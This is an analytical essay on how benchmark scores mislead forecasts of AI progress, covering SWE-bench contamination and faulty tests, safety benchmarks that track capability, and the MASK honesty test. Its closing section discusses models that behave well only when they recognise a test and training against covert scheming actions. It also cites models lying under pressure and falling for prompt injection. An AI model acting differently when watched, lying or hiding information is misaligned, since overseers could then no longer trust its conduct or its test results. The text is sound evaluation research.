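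The faster trend has been more accurate. A straight line through the record-setting reasoning models from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 gives a score of about 168 for early November 2026. Fable 5.2 scored six points higher, which is about five months of progress, though up to half of the gap may come from the revision that raised GPT-6 Astra's score. One model is not enough to show that the trend has bent again.

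Using the index to predict how well models do ordinary work is riskier than using it to predict their scores on new benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

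## SWE-bench and other tests that stopped measuring progress

Epoch's index and METR's time horizon both depend on individual tests, and few tests stay useful for long. A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Contamination, in which test items end up in the training data, can spoil a test even earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

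OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, in August 2024, and developers soon began quoting scores on it when they launched new models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that gains on the test increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training.

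### How SWE-bench works

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, has 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. More than a third (850) come from the web framework Django (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). Each problem starts from an issue (a bug report or request on the code-sharing site GitHub) and the pull request (PR), or proposed code change, that resolved it.

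The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. It writes a change, and a program then runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass once someone fixes the issue. Tests in the second group pass before and after the fix, so they check whether the model's change broke anything else. The model solves the problem only if every test passes.

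Some of these tests were unfair from the start because they were written to check one particular fix. To remove the worst cases, OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 problems, with three people checking each, and kept 500.

A score also depends on the scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and edit files. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores on the same problems rose significantly after a major upgrade to Epoch's scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026. Epoch's main chart now leaves out the earlier results. Plotting them with the later ones would have made the effect of the upgrade look like a jump in model ability.

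### A ceiling made of faulty tests

In the six months before OpenAI's announcement, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether faulty problems caused the remaining failures, OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the reviews found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the problem description did not mention.

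One faulty problem comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The task is to make a diagram-drawing feature use type hints, notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The human programmer's fix happened to include a new function named "get_annotation", and the tests import that function by name. A model can do everything described in the issue and still fail because it used a different name. In another problem, from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests cover three issues but only one is described to the model.

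The faulty problems number about 82, or 16.4% of the full 500. Epoch AI had earlier been confident that the share was between 5% and 10%. If a share *f* of the problems is impossible and a model solves a share *q* of the others, then

score = (1 − *f*)*q*.

With *f* = 0.164, a perfect programmer would score only 83.6%. The table shows an invented series of models whose failures on the sound problems halve every year.

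| Year | Sound problems solved | Score on whole test | Log-odds, sound problems | Log-odds, whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50.2% | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 80% | 66.9% | 1.39 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 90% | 75.2% | 2.20 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 95% | 79.4% | 2.94 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 97.5% | 81.5% | 3.66 | 1.48 |

The annual gain in the score shrinks from 16.7 points to 2.1. Gains in percentage points would shrink on a flawless test too, so forecasters often convert scores to log-odds. On the sound problems, this conversion shows fairly steady progress. On the whole test, it shows progress slowing to a stop, because log-odds assume a maximum of 100% and the faulty problems make the real maximum lower. A forecaster who doesn't know about the faulty problems will wrongly conclude that AI progress has slowed.

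If neither record-setting model passed any faulty problem, the rise in the top score from 74.9% to 80.9% means that success on the sound problems rose from 89.6% to 96.8%. The failure rate on those problems would then have fallen by more than two-thirds in six months.

### Contamination near the ceiling

However, models pass some of the faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, required an "edit_only" parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2". Django added it in version 4.1.

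If 31 of the later record-holder's passes also came from faulty problems and none of the earlier one's did, both models would have solved about the same number of sound problems, roughly 374 out of 418. The six-point rise in the score could therefore reflect either a two-thirds fall in failures or no progress.

To see how widespread contamination was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the human fix or specific wording for at least some problems. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task and its solution when given only the problem's identification number.

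These examples prove that models had seen some of the problems, but not how many passes depended on that exposure, since a model that has seen a fix might have found it anyway. This matters most near the ceiling, where few sound problems remain unsolved and further gains must come increasingly from problems that skill alone cannot solve. As in the jade argument, those extra passes are evidence about memory, though they raise the score just as earlier passes did.

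### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Tests can also pass code that a project's maintainers, the people who decide what goes into it, would reject. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026) examined whether maintainers would merge models' changes into a project's main code. Four maintainers from three of the 12 projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests. The changes covered 95 problems and came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

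The maintainers did not know who had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted years earlier, and said they would merge only 68%. METR treated this figure as the best achievable result, so a model with a merge rate of 34% received an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The adjusted merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores (standard error 2.7). Some rejected changes were only untidy, but others broke unrelated code or did not fix the issue.

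METR does not conclude that the models lacked the ability to do better. Each had a single attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style.

The study is much weaker evidence about the trend. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, merge rates rose faster than test scores. Anyone who read the test score as the share of real issues a model could resolve was too optimistic, but the maintainers' reviews don't show whether the rate of improvement was also exaggerated.

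One of METR's checks seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one problem. Much of the gap is probably because OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests would reject some correct solutions, while METR's maintainers judged particular changes, which could be wrong even if the tests they failed were unfair. OpenAI also chose problems that were hard for o3. Still, METR's result is a reason to treat the 83.6% ceiling as approximate.

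### Rebuilding a test from scratch

Researchers can find out how much a score depends on the old test items by making new ones the same way. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did this for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections that researchers had been using for almost ten years. For ImageNet, they gathered 10,000 new photographs from the same website and a similar period as the originals, and gave paid annotators the same instructions. They also made 2,000 new items for CIFAR-10, which has much smaller images.

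Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. By one measure, the drop on ImageNet was as large as five years of progress. Yet the models ranked in almost the same order as before.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the scores dropped because the new images were a little harder. When they built a test from only the easiest candidate images, models scored almost exactly as they had on the original test. Chance could account for only about one point of the drop. If years of adjusting models to the old images had caused it, the newest models should have fallen furthest, since their designers had the most opportunity to adjust them, but they fell slightly less than the older ones.

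They also stressed that each point gained on the old tests corresponded to more than one point on the new ones, but that finding depends on the scale used. The table compares AlexNet, an early network, with the model that scored highest on the original tests.

| | Original ImageNet test | New ImageNet test |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| Gain in percentage points | 26.4 | 28.2 |
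| Gain in log-odds | 1.32 | 1.20 |

Progress looks slightly faster on the new test in percentage points and slightly slower in log-odds. On either scale, most of the improvement carried over to images that were new to the models. The finding that the ranking stayed nearly unchanged is even firmer, because it doesn't depend on the scale.

A later replication with language models had a less uniform result. GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) created GSM1k, a set of 1,205 similar problems written by people without AI help.

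"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" gives more evidence than Recht's team did that its new problems were no harder than the old ones. The new problems matched those in GSM8k in the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. Annotators shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models that predated GSM8k, and so could not have trained on it, scored about the same on both sets.

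Some models lost as much as 8% on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every model size, while the leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to lose more accuracy, which suggests partial memorisation. But Zhang and colleagues found that even the affected models had learned some arithmetic. For example, Phi-2 lost six points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

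When all models' scores fall together on a new version of a test, as on ImageNet, the old score levels were misleading, but forecasters can still use the ranking and most of the trend. When only some model families' scores fall, as on GSM1k, the ranking is unreliable too, at least among models with close scores. A trend line through the leading models of 2024 would have held up on the new problems, but a chart of small open models could have exaggerated their progress.

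### The replacements

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic problems. The best score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating from another audit that about 30% of the problems were broken.

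If models could pass none of the broken problems, the best possible score would be about 70%, well below what they had already achieved. One reason they scored higher is that some broken problems have tests so thin that an incomplete solution can pass. Reviewers gave this as the main fault in 9.4% of the set, but they judged 34.1% broken altogether. If models failed the 24.7% with other faults, the best possible score would be about 75%, still below what they achieved. They must therefore have passed some problems with unfair tests or misleading descriptions, whether by luck, memory or good guesses about what the tests required. An audit can show that a test is unreliable without setting a firm upper limit on its scores.

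Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every published leaderboard include an audit trail. The trail would contain audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on only the problems that pass the audit. The second score would be especially useful for forecasting, because a rise in the full score without a rise in the second would be a clear warning.

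A newer test, FrontierCode, is meant to include the maintainer's judgement in the score. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 projects. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote detailed marking criteria. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and others earn a weighted score for correctness, style and similar qualities.

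In one task, the model must create a helper function for warning messages and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of longer warnings and an older method for the rest. The maintainer counted this as an essential fault because a later change to the helper would affect only the first line of those warnings. A conventional test would not have caught the fault because users would see the same output.

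A FrontierCode score means little without the name of the subset, because it depends heavily on which tasks are included. Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 51.8% on all 150, which implies about 55% on the middle 50 and 87% on the easiest 50.

In October 2026, the coding company Cognition released a new version of its test. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has tasks from 55% more projects than the previous version, 43% more essential criteria, and model solutions that change 89% more lines of code. Cognition published scores for eight AI models on both versions.

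| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

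This is the closest recent counterpart to the ImageNet and GSM1k studies, but the designers made the tasks harder on purpose, so a large drop in scores is not evidence of contamination. Most of the models keep their order, but the gaps between them widen. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which were 0.3 points apart on the old version, swap places. Only SWE-2, Cognition's own model, changes rank by much, dropping from third to sixth. A straight line between the results for Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra would predict about 35% for SWE-2 on the new version, 11 points above its actual score.

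Cognition made SWE-2 by giving Kimi K3 further reinforcement learning. This raised its score by 5.8 points on the old version, 1.1, and by 6.2 on the new one, so the skill it learned carried over. But judging by the other models, a 5.8-point lead on the old version should have more than doubled on the new one. The training may have suited tasks like those in version 1.1 better than larger ones. A fresh set of tasks as difficult as the old ones would help show whether task size or familiarity explains why the lead grew so little.

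FrontierCode's tasks are private, which reduces the risk of contamination but prevents outsiders from auditing them as OpenAI audited SWE-bench. The standard needs checking too, since maintainers disagree about what is good enough. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the designers changed the solution the project had originally accepted. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists the two versions as separate tests, which avoids a false nine-point drop in the best score.

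### One name, different tasks

Terminal-Bench, which tests how well models carry out tasks through a computer's command line, has changed a lot between versions while keeping the same name. In one task from version 4.0, a model must rewrite part of a Python library to run at least 5,000 times faster. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives seven models' scores on versions 2.1 and 4.0.

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 4 | Difference in points |
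|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% | 65.5 |
| Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% | 35.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% | 32.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 37.3% | 51.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 20.3% | 68.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% | 66.8 |
| SWE-1.7 | 81.5% | 7.6% | 73.9 |

Version 2.1 was close to saturation. Its top six models scored within 4.5 points of one another, while the same six were spread across almost 38 points on version 4. SWE-2 fell from first on version 2.1 to fourth on version 4, where it scored less than half as much as GPT-6 Astra.

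A chart of "the best Terminal-Bench score" would fall from 92.8% to 57.9% at the change of version, although the models were the same. No single correction would splice the two versions together. Adding 32 percentage points to version 4 scores would align the versions for GPT-6 Astra, but SWE-2 would need more than 65. The height of the rest of the line would therefore depend on which model was used to link the versions. A forecaster would do better to start a new line with version 4, even though it would have fewer data points.

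### Do realistic tasks help?

The Remote Labor Index avoids artificial problems by giving AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

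Scores on realistic tasks are better evidence of how a model would do at paid work of the same kind. The evaluators judge the finished product, so a model can't fail just because it gave a function an unexpected name. Varied projects are also harder to pass with a single trick, as Block's argument about simple and demanding tasks would suggest. But a high score doesn't show that a model can do all office work, since Fable 5.2 fell short in Hong's trial at Epoch.

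Realism is a much weaker reason to extend the line. Another gain of 38.8 points over the next 13 months would bring the score to 80%. The same gain in log-odds would bring it to 95%, and multiplying the score by the same factor again would give 680%, which is impossible. The projection also depends on which models are chosen. In Anthropic's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%, half of Fable 5.2's score.

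Scoring whole projects, like exact-match scoring, can make steady improvement look explosive. Suppose a project has ten parts that succeed or fail independently, and all ten must be good enough for the project to pass. If the project score rises from 2.5% to 41.3%, the success rate per part has risen from 69% to 92%. The score has grown more than 16-fold, while the rate per part has grown by a third. The project score matters more to a client who needs the whole project, but the rate per part may be easier to extrapolate.

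A score of 100% is also the wrong target for human-level work. If an agent were exactly as good as the professionals and *T* were the share of projects on which the evaluators saw no difference, its expected score would be

0.5 + *T*/2.

With ties on a fifth of the projects, a score of 60% would mean that agents match professionals. To score higher, agents would have to produce better work than professionals, and developers might need different training methods to achieve that.

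A second batch of freelance projects, chosen by the same rules and kept private, would test whether models benefit from familiarity with the originals, as GSM1k did for arithmetic. If models from 2025 and 2026 improved equally on both batches, forecasters could rule out that familiarity as the cause.

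## Safety benchmarks that rise with general capability

Developers also test whether models are truthful, fair and hard to misuse, and more capable models score higher on many of these safety benchmarks. A rising score could mean that developers have learned to make models safer, or only that newer models know more and reason better. In the second case, the score is just another measure of the capability trend. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) proposed a way to identify benchmarks with this problem. The title is the paper's term for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

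### Correlating safety with capability

Ren's team tested 26 chat models, trained to follow instructions, on 12 ordinary capability benchmarks. Like Epoch AI in its search for a common factor, they used the first principal component of the results as a capability score, which accounted for 71% of the variation. They then ran the same models on safety benchmarks, scored so that higher meant safer, and calculated the rank correlation between safety and capability.

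| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| AdvGLUE++ | Understanding deliberately altered text | 0.46 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
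| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the 12 capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren's team concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability, and treated correlations below 0.40 as low. That cutoff suits a sample of 26 models, because two unrelated rankings of that many models will have a correlation between about −0.4 and 0.4 roughly 95% of the time. The results for Discrim-Eval and GCG are therefore compatible with no relation to capability.

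Researchers have used QuALITY and GPQA to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models that know more than their supervisors. GPQA scores had a correlation of 0.78 with general capability, which is unsurprising because GPQA tests whether a model can answer hard science questions, not whether people can supervise it.

A safety benchmark's correlation with general capability can depend more on small differences in design than on its topic. BBQ, a test of social bias, has two halves. In one, the text leaves the question open, so a confident answer about one group suggests a stereotype. This half had a correlation of −0.37 with capability. In the other, the text supplies the answer, and the correlation was 0.77 because this half mostly tests reading. BBQ includes the second half only as a comparison, but Google has reported it as a safety result.

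Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, shows how a metric can mix the two properties. The Brier score, a measure of squared error, has two parts:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *c*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *c* is the model's confidence and *p* is the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part is zero for each. Their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. Lower is better, so the second model looks better calibrated, but only because it is more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while the square root of the first part had a correlation of only 0.20.

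### Safety at fixed capability

A safety score can rise every year even if developers make no progress on safety in particular. In an invented example, a company releases a small and a large model each year, and every model's safety score is 10 plus half its capability score.

| Year | Small model: capability | Small model: safety | Large model: capability | Large model: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
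| 2024 | 60 | 40 | 80 | 50 |
| 2025 | 80 | 50 | 100 | 60 |
| 2026 | 100 | 60 | 120 | 70 |

The company could truthfully announce that its best model gains ten points of safety a year. But the small model of 2025 is exactly as capable as the large model of 2024, and exactly as safe. A forecaster can separate the two effects by fitting

safety score = *a* + *b* × capability + *c* × year.

In the example, *b* is 0.5 and *c*, the yearly change in safety at fixed capability, is zero. If the small model of 2026 had scored 66 instead of 60, capability would not explain the extra six points. As in Ivanov's formula for capability at fixed pretraining loss, the year stands for everything else that changed, so *c* would also be positive if developers had merely trained on questions like those in the test.

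The small models are essential. With only the large ones, capability and year would rise together, making it impossible to estimate *b* and *c* separately.

*Safetywashing* uses correlations to identify benchmarks on which capability could have produced a rising trend, but these correlations do not measure how much safety at fixed capability has changed. If a new training method added six points to the safety score of all 26 models, their order and the correlation would stay the same.

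### Trends that reversed

On some tests, the relation between scores and capability has changed direction. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a true but unhelpful answer about glass, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person.

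Lin's team attributed the decline to imitation. Superstitions are common on the web, so a model that predicts web text better also repeats them more often. When the team changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, larger models did better, as usual.

The selection of questions may have exaggerated the decline. The team dropped questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly, which left 437, and then wrote 380 more based on that experience. Such a filter lowers the largest model's score relative to the others. But scores also fell with size in the GPT-Neo/J family, which the team had not used for filtering, so the filter cannot fully explain the decline.

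The early trend therefore showed how well models trained mainly to predict web text reproduced popular errors. Lin and colleagues doubted that models five times as large would do much better, and expected more from fine-tuning. By 2024, the correlation between capability and scores on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA was 0.81 for chat models. It was 0.70 for 27 base models, which had not had the chat models' instruction training, so fine-tuning cannot account for the whole reversal. Larger models may have learned to tell facts from misconceptions, and their training data may also have included the questions, which have been public since 2021.

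The correlation with capability also depends on the scoring rule. Lin's team counted "No comment" as truthful. When chat models wrote their own answers, the correlation was 0.33 for truthfulness alone and 0.73 when answers also had to be informative.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports more reversals, from a contest that offered prizes for tasks on which larger models do worse. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won. In one, the model must complete "A beagle is not a type of" with either "dog" or "pigeon". Small models score near chance, while larger ones associate "beagle" with "dog", fail to account for the "not", and score below chance. The organisers confirmed the declines on models that contestants could not access, so the trends were genuine over the range of sizes tested.

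The declines often did not continue in larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) repeated the tests on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. As the models grew, scores fell and then recovered on six of the 11 tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on four. Wei's team suggested that medium-sized models had become good enough to do an easier "distractor" task, such as matching beagles with dogs, while the largest could ignore it and do the real one. Even where scores recovered, the largest model was often no better than the smallest.

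One of the tasks asked whether a logical conclusion was correct, and the right answer was always "Yes". Small models scored close to 100%, larger ones close to zero, and GPT-4 was nearly perfect again. The small models probably just favoured "Yes", in which case their scores did not measure logical ability and the later drop did not show a loss of it.

On other tests, scores kept falling as models were scaled up, or rose and then fell. In one test, a model must end the quote "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy" instead of the usual "fonder". GPT-4 did worse on such problems than every GPT-3 model. Another test covered prompt injection, in which the text a model is processing contains an unwanted command. Scores improved up to about 10²¹ training calculations and then fell. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models were better at following instructions, including the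 ones they should have ignored.

Researchers still find declines in performance. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which larger open models, with up to 405 billion parameters, do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks designed so that accuracy falls as models reason for longer. Researchers looked for declines in both cases, so the results show that declines exist but not how common they are or whether they will continue in larger models.

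### Separating honesty from accuracy

TruthfulQA cannot distinguish a model that believes a falsehood from one that knows the truth and says something else. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, designed a test for the second kind of failure. It has 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable claim, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers ask a model about the claim neutrally, several times, and treat a consistent answer as its belief. Separately, they give it a prompt that creates pressure to state something false, for instance in a press statement. Another model extracts the claim from each response, and the researchers count a lie if the statement under pressure contradicts the belief:

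honesty score = 1 − share of examples with a lie

Accuracy is a separate score that compares a model's beliefs with the truth. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Lie rates for ten leading models ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2.

The scoring rule could have produced part of the negative correlation. The researchers count a statement as a lie only if the model has a consistent belief that it contradicts, and larger models have consistent beliefs more often. Suppose a small model has beliefs on 50% of the examples and a large one on 90%, and both contradict 40% of their beliefs under pressure. Their honesty scores are 80% and 64%, although they are equally prone to lie. The forum post *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems* reports slightly weaker but still negative correlations for other versions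 of the metric, so this effect is probably not the whole cause.

The ability to follow instructions is another possible cause. In 27% of the examples in MASK's private set, the instructions give the model a fact and encourage it to tell the user something false. A weak model that fails to follow these instructions will look honest by accident.

MASK also provides direct evidence about safety at fixed capability, because it compares scores for the same model used in different ways. Adding an instruction to be honest raised Llama-2-7B's score by 12.2 points and Llama-2-13B's by 8.8. Adjusting the models' internal representations raised their scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points, respectively.

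Developers' choices have since widened the differences between models' scores. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses the 500 private examples, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored 72%. With reasoning switched on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95%, close to the leaderboard's best score of 96%. GPT-4.5 scored 57%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and Llama 4 Maverick 50%.

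In 2026, *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* reported early results for seven newer models. Accuracy still rose with compute, and most of the models still followed the earlier trend of honesty falling as compute rose. Two were far more honest than that trend predicted and also ranked at or near the top for accuracy. Developers rarely publish training compute, so the models' exact positions on the chart are uncertain. Even so, the two clear exceptions show that more capable models do not have to lie more.

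Training explains at least some of the variation. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model to be honest reduced its rate of lying, as measured by MASK. Earlier that year, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company had released a coding model with a lie rate of 71.9%, above its own limit of 50%. SpaceXAI's more recent *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* list a test called "MASK-Rectified", whose scores may not be comparable with the older ones.

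In its honesty score, Scale Labs counts a response as not lying if it is evasive or if the model has no belief on the question. Such responses make up roughly 25% to 35% of the total, so a model that scores 96% may have stated its belief openly in only 61% to 71% of cases. The prompt writers also tested their prompts on specific models from 2024, including versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, so the prompts may be less likely to make later models lie.

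### What the correlations leave open

Some kinds of safety depend on capability. A model that knows which drugs interact will give safer medical advice, and patients benefit whether or not anyone was working on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues accept this, but argue that such problems will shrink as models improve, so safety researchers should work on problems that won't. The same growth in knowledge also raises scores on questions about weapons, so a gain of this kind doesn't mean that overall risk has fallen.

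The correlations also depend on which models are in the sample. All 26 chat models had downloadable weights, and eight came from one family, Qwen 1.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 110 billion parameters. On a test of recognising false answers, the correlation with capability was 0.47 for base models and 0.18 for chat models. For sycophancy, the two correlations were almost the same.

A narrower range of models would usually give lower correlations. Suppose safety and capability have an ordinary linear correlation *r* in a broad sample, and a second sample has only a fraction *u* of the first one's spread in capability. If the underlying relation stays the same, the new correlation is

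*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

With *r* = 0.8 and *u* = 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.32. A benchmark could therefore look independent of capability among frontier models, even though a given gain in capability still raised the safety score by the same amount.

A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark valid, as Ren's team points out. Scores decided by coin tosses would have a correlation near zero and would measure nothing. A useful safety benchmark also needs evidence that its scores change when researchers alter the property it is meant to measure, and that they predict behaviour outside the test. MASK has some evidence of the first kind. For the second, its designers showed only that GPT-4o's later admissions of lying agreed with their labels in 84% of cases, and those admissions were also made inside a test.

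### Which trend to extend

For benchmarks such as QuALITY and ETHICS, a forecaster can extend the capability trend and convert it into a safety score, as long as the new models resemble those used to estimate the relation between capability and safety scores. The result is a forecast of reading skill or moral knowledge. It should not count as additional good news beyond the capability forecast, because both come from the same trend.

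Projecting a trend in safety at fixed capability requires results for equally capable models from several years, which neither *Safetywashing* nor MASK provides. The experiments with Llama 2 show that a new method can raise honesty immediately, but one improvement does not establish a trend. If a developer keeps the same honesty training, the best guess is that its next model will score about the same, rather than improve by the same amount again.

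Neither trend can safely be extended to predict honesty across the whole industry. The correlation of −0.60 came from a particular mix of developers in early 2025, and some of them have since changed how they train. Extending each developer's record separately would be better but not fully reliable, since Claude's scores stayed at 72% from one model to the next and then rose sharply. Developers could make such forecasts much easier by publishing results for a small and a large model from every generation, before and after safety training.

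## Falling rates of misbehaviour in alignment tests

An alignment test gives a model a chance to do something its developer does not want, such as deceiving a user or getting around a security control, and measures how often the model does it. In 2025 and 2026, developers reported steep falls in these rates. But many models can tell a test from ordinary use, an ability known as evaluation awareness (the term does not imply consciousness). A falling rate could therefore mean that newer models behave well in general, or only when they recognise a test.

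### Two descriptions of good behaviour

The descriptions "behaves well" and "behaves well when it recognises a test" imply the same results on every test a model recognises, but may imply different behaviour in use. The second description therefore resembles "grue", which applies, as "green" does, to every emerald examined so far.

However, nobody knows of any process that would make the unexamined emeralds blue, whereas training could plausibly produce a model that behaves well only in tests. This could happen because the situations in which developers reward good behaviour often look like tests. Researchers can also gather evidence about which description is correct before anything goes wrong, by changing how likely a model is to recognise a test or by comparing its conduct in tests and in use.

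In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. The laboratory results were consistent with both "clean" and "clean when tested", but measurements on the road showed that only the second was true.

Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its tests. It misbehaves at rate *m*₁ when it recognises a test and *m*₂ when it does not, so

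measured rate = *a m*₁ + (1 − *a*)*m*₂.

The table uses invented rates of 1% for *m*₁ and 20% for *m*₂, and assumes that the model never mistakes real use for a test.

| Share of tests recognised | Misbehaviour in tests | Misbehaviour in use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.1% | 20% |
| 50% | 10.5% | 20% |
| 90% | 2.9% | 20% |

The measured rate falls by more than four-fifths while conduct in use stays the same.

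### Training against covert actions

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) was a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding or distorting relevant information. On 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

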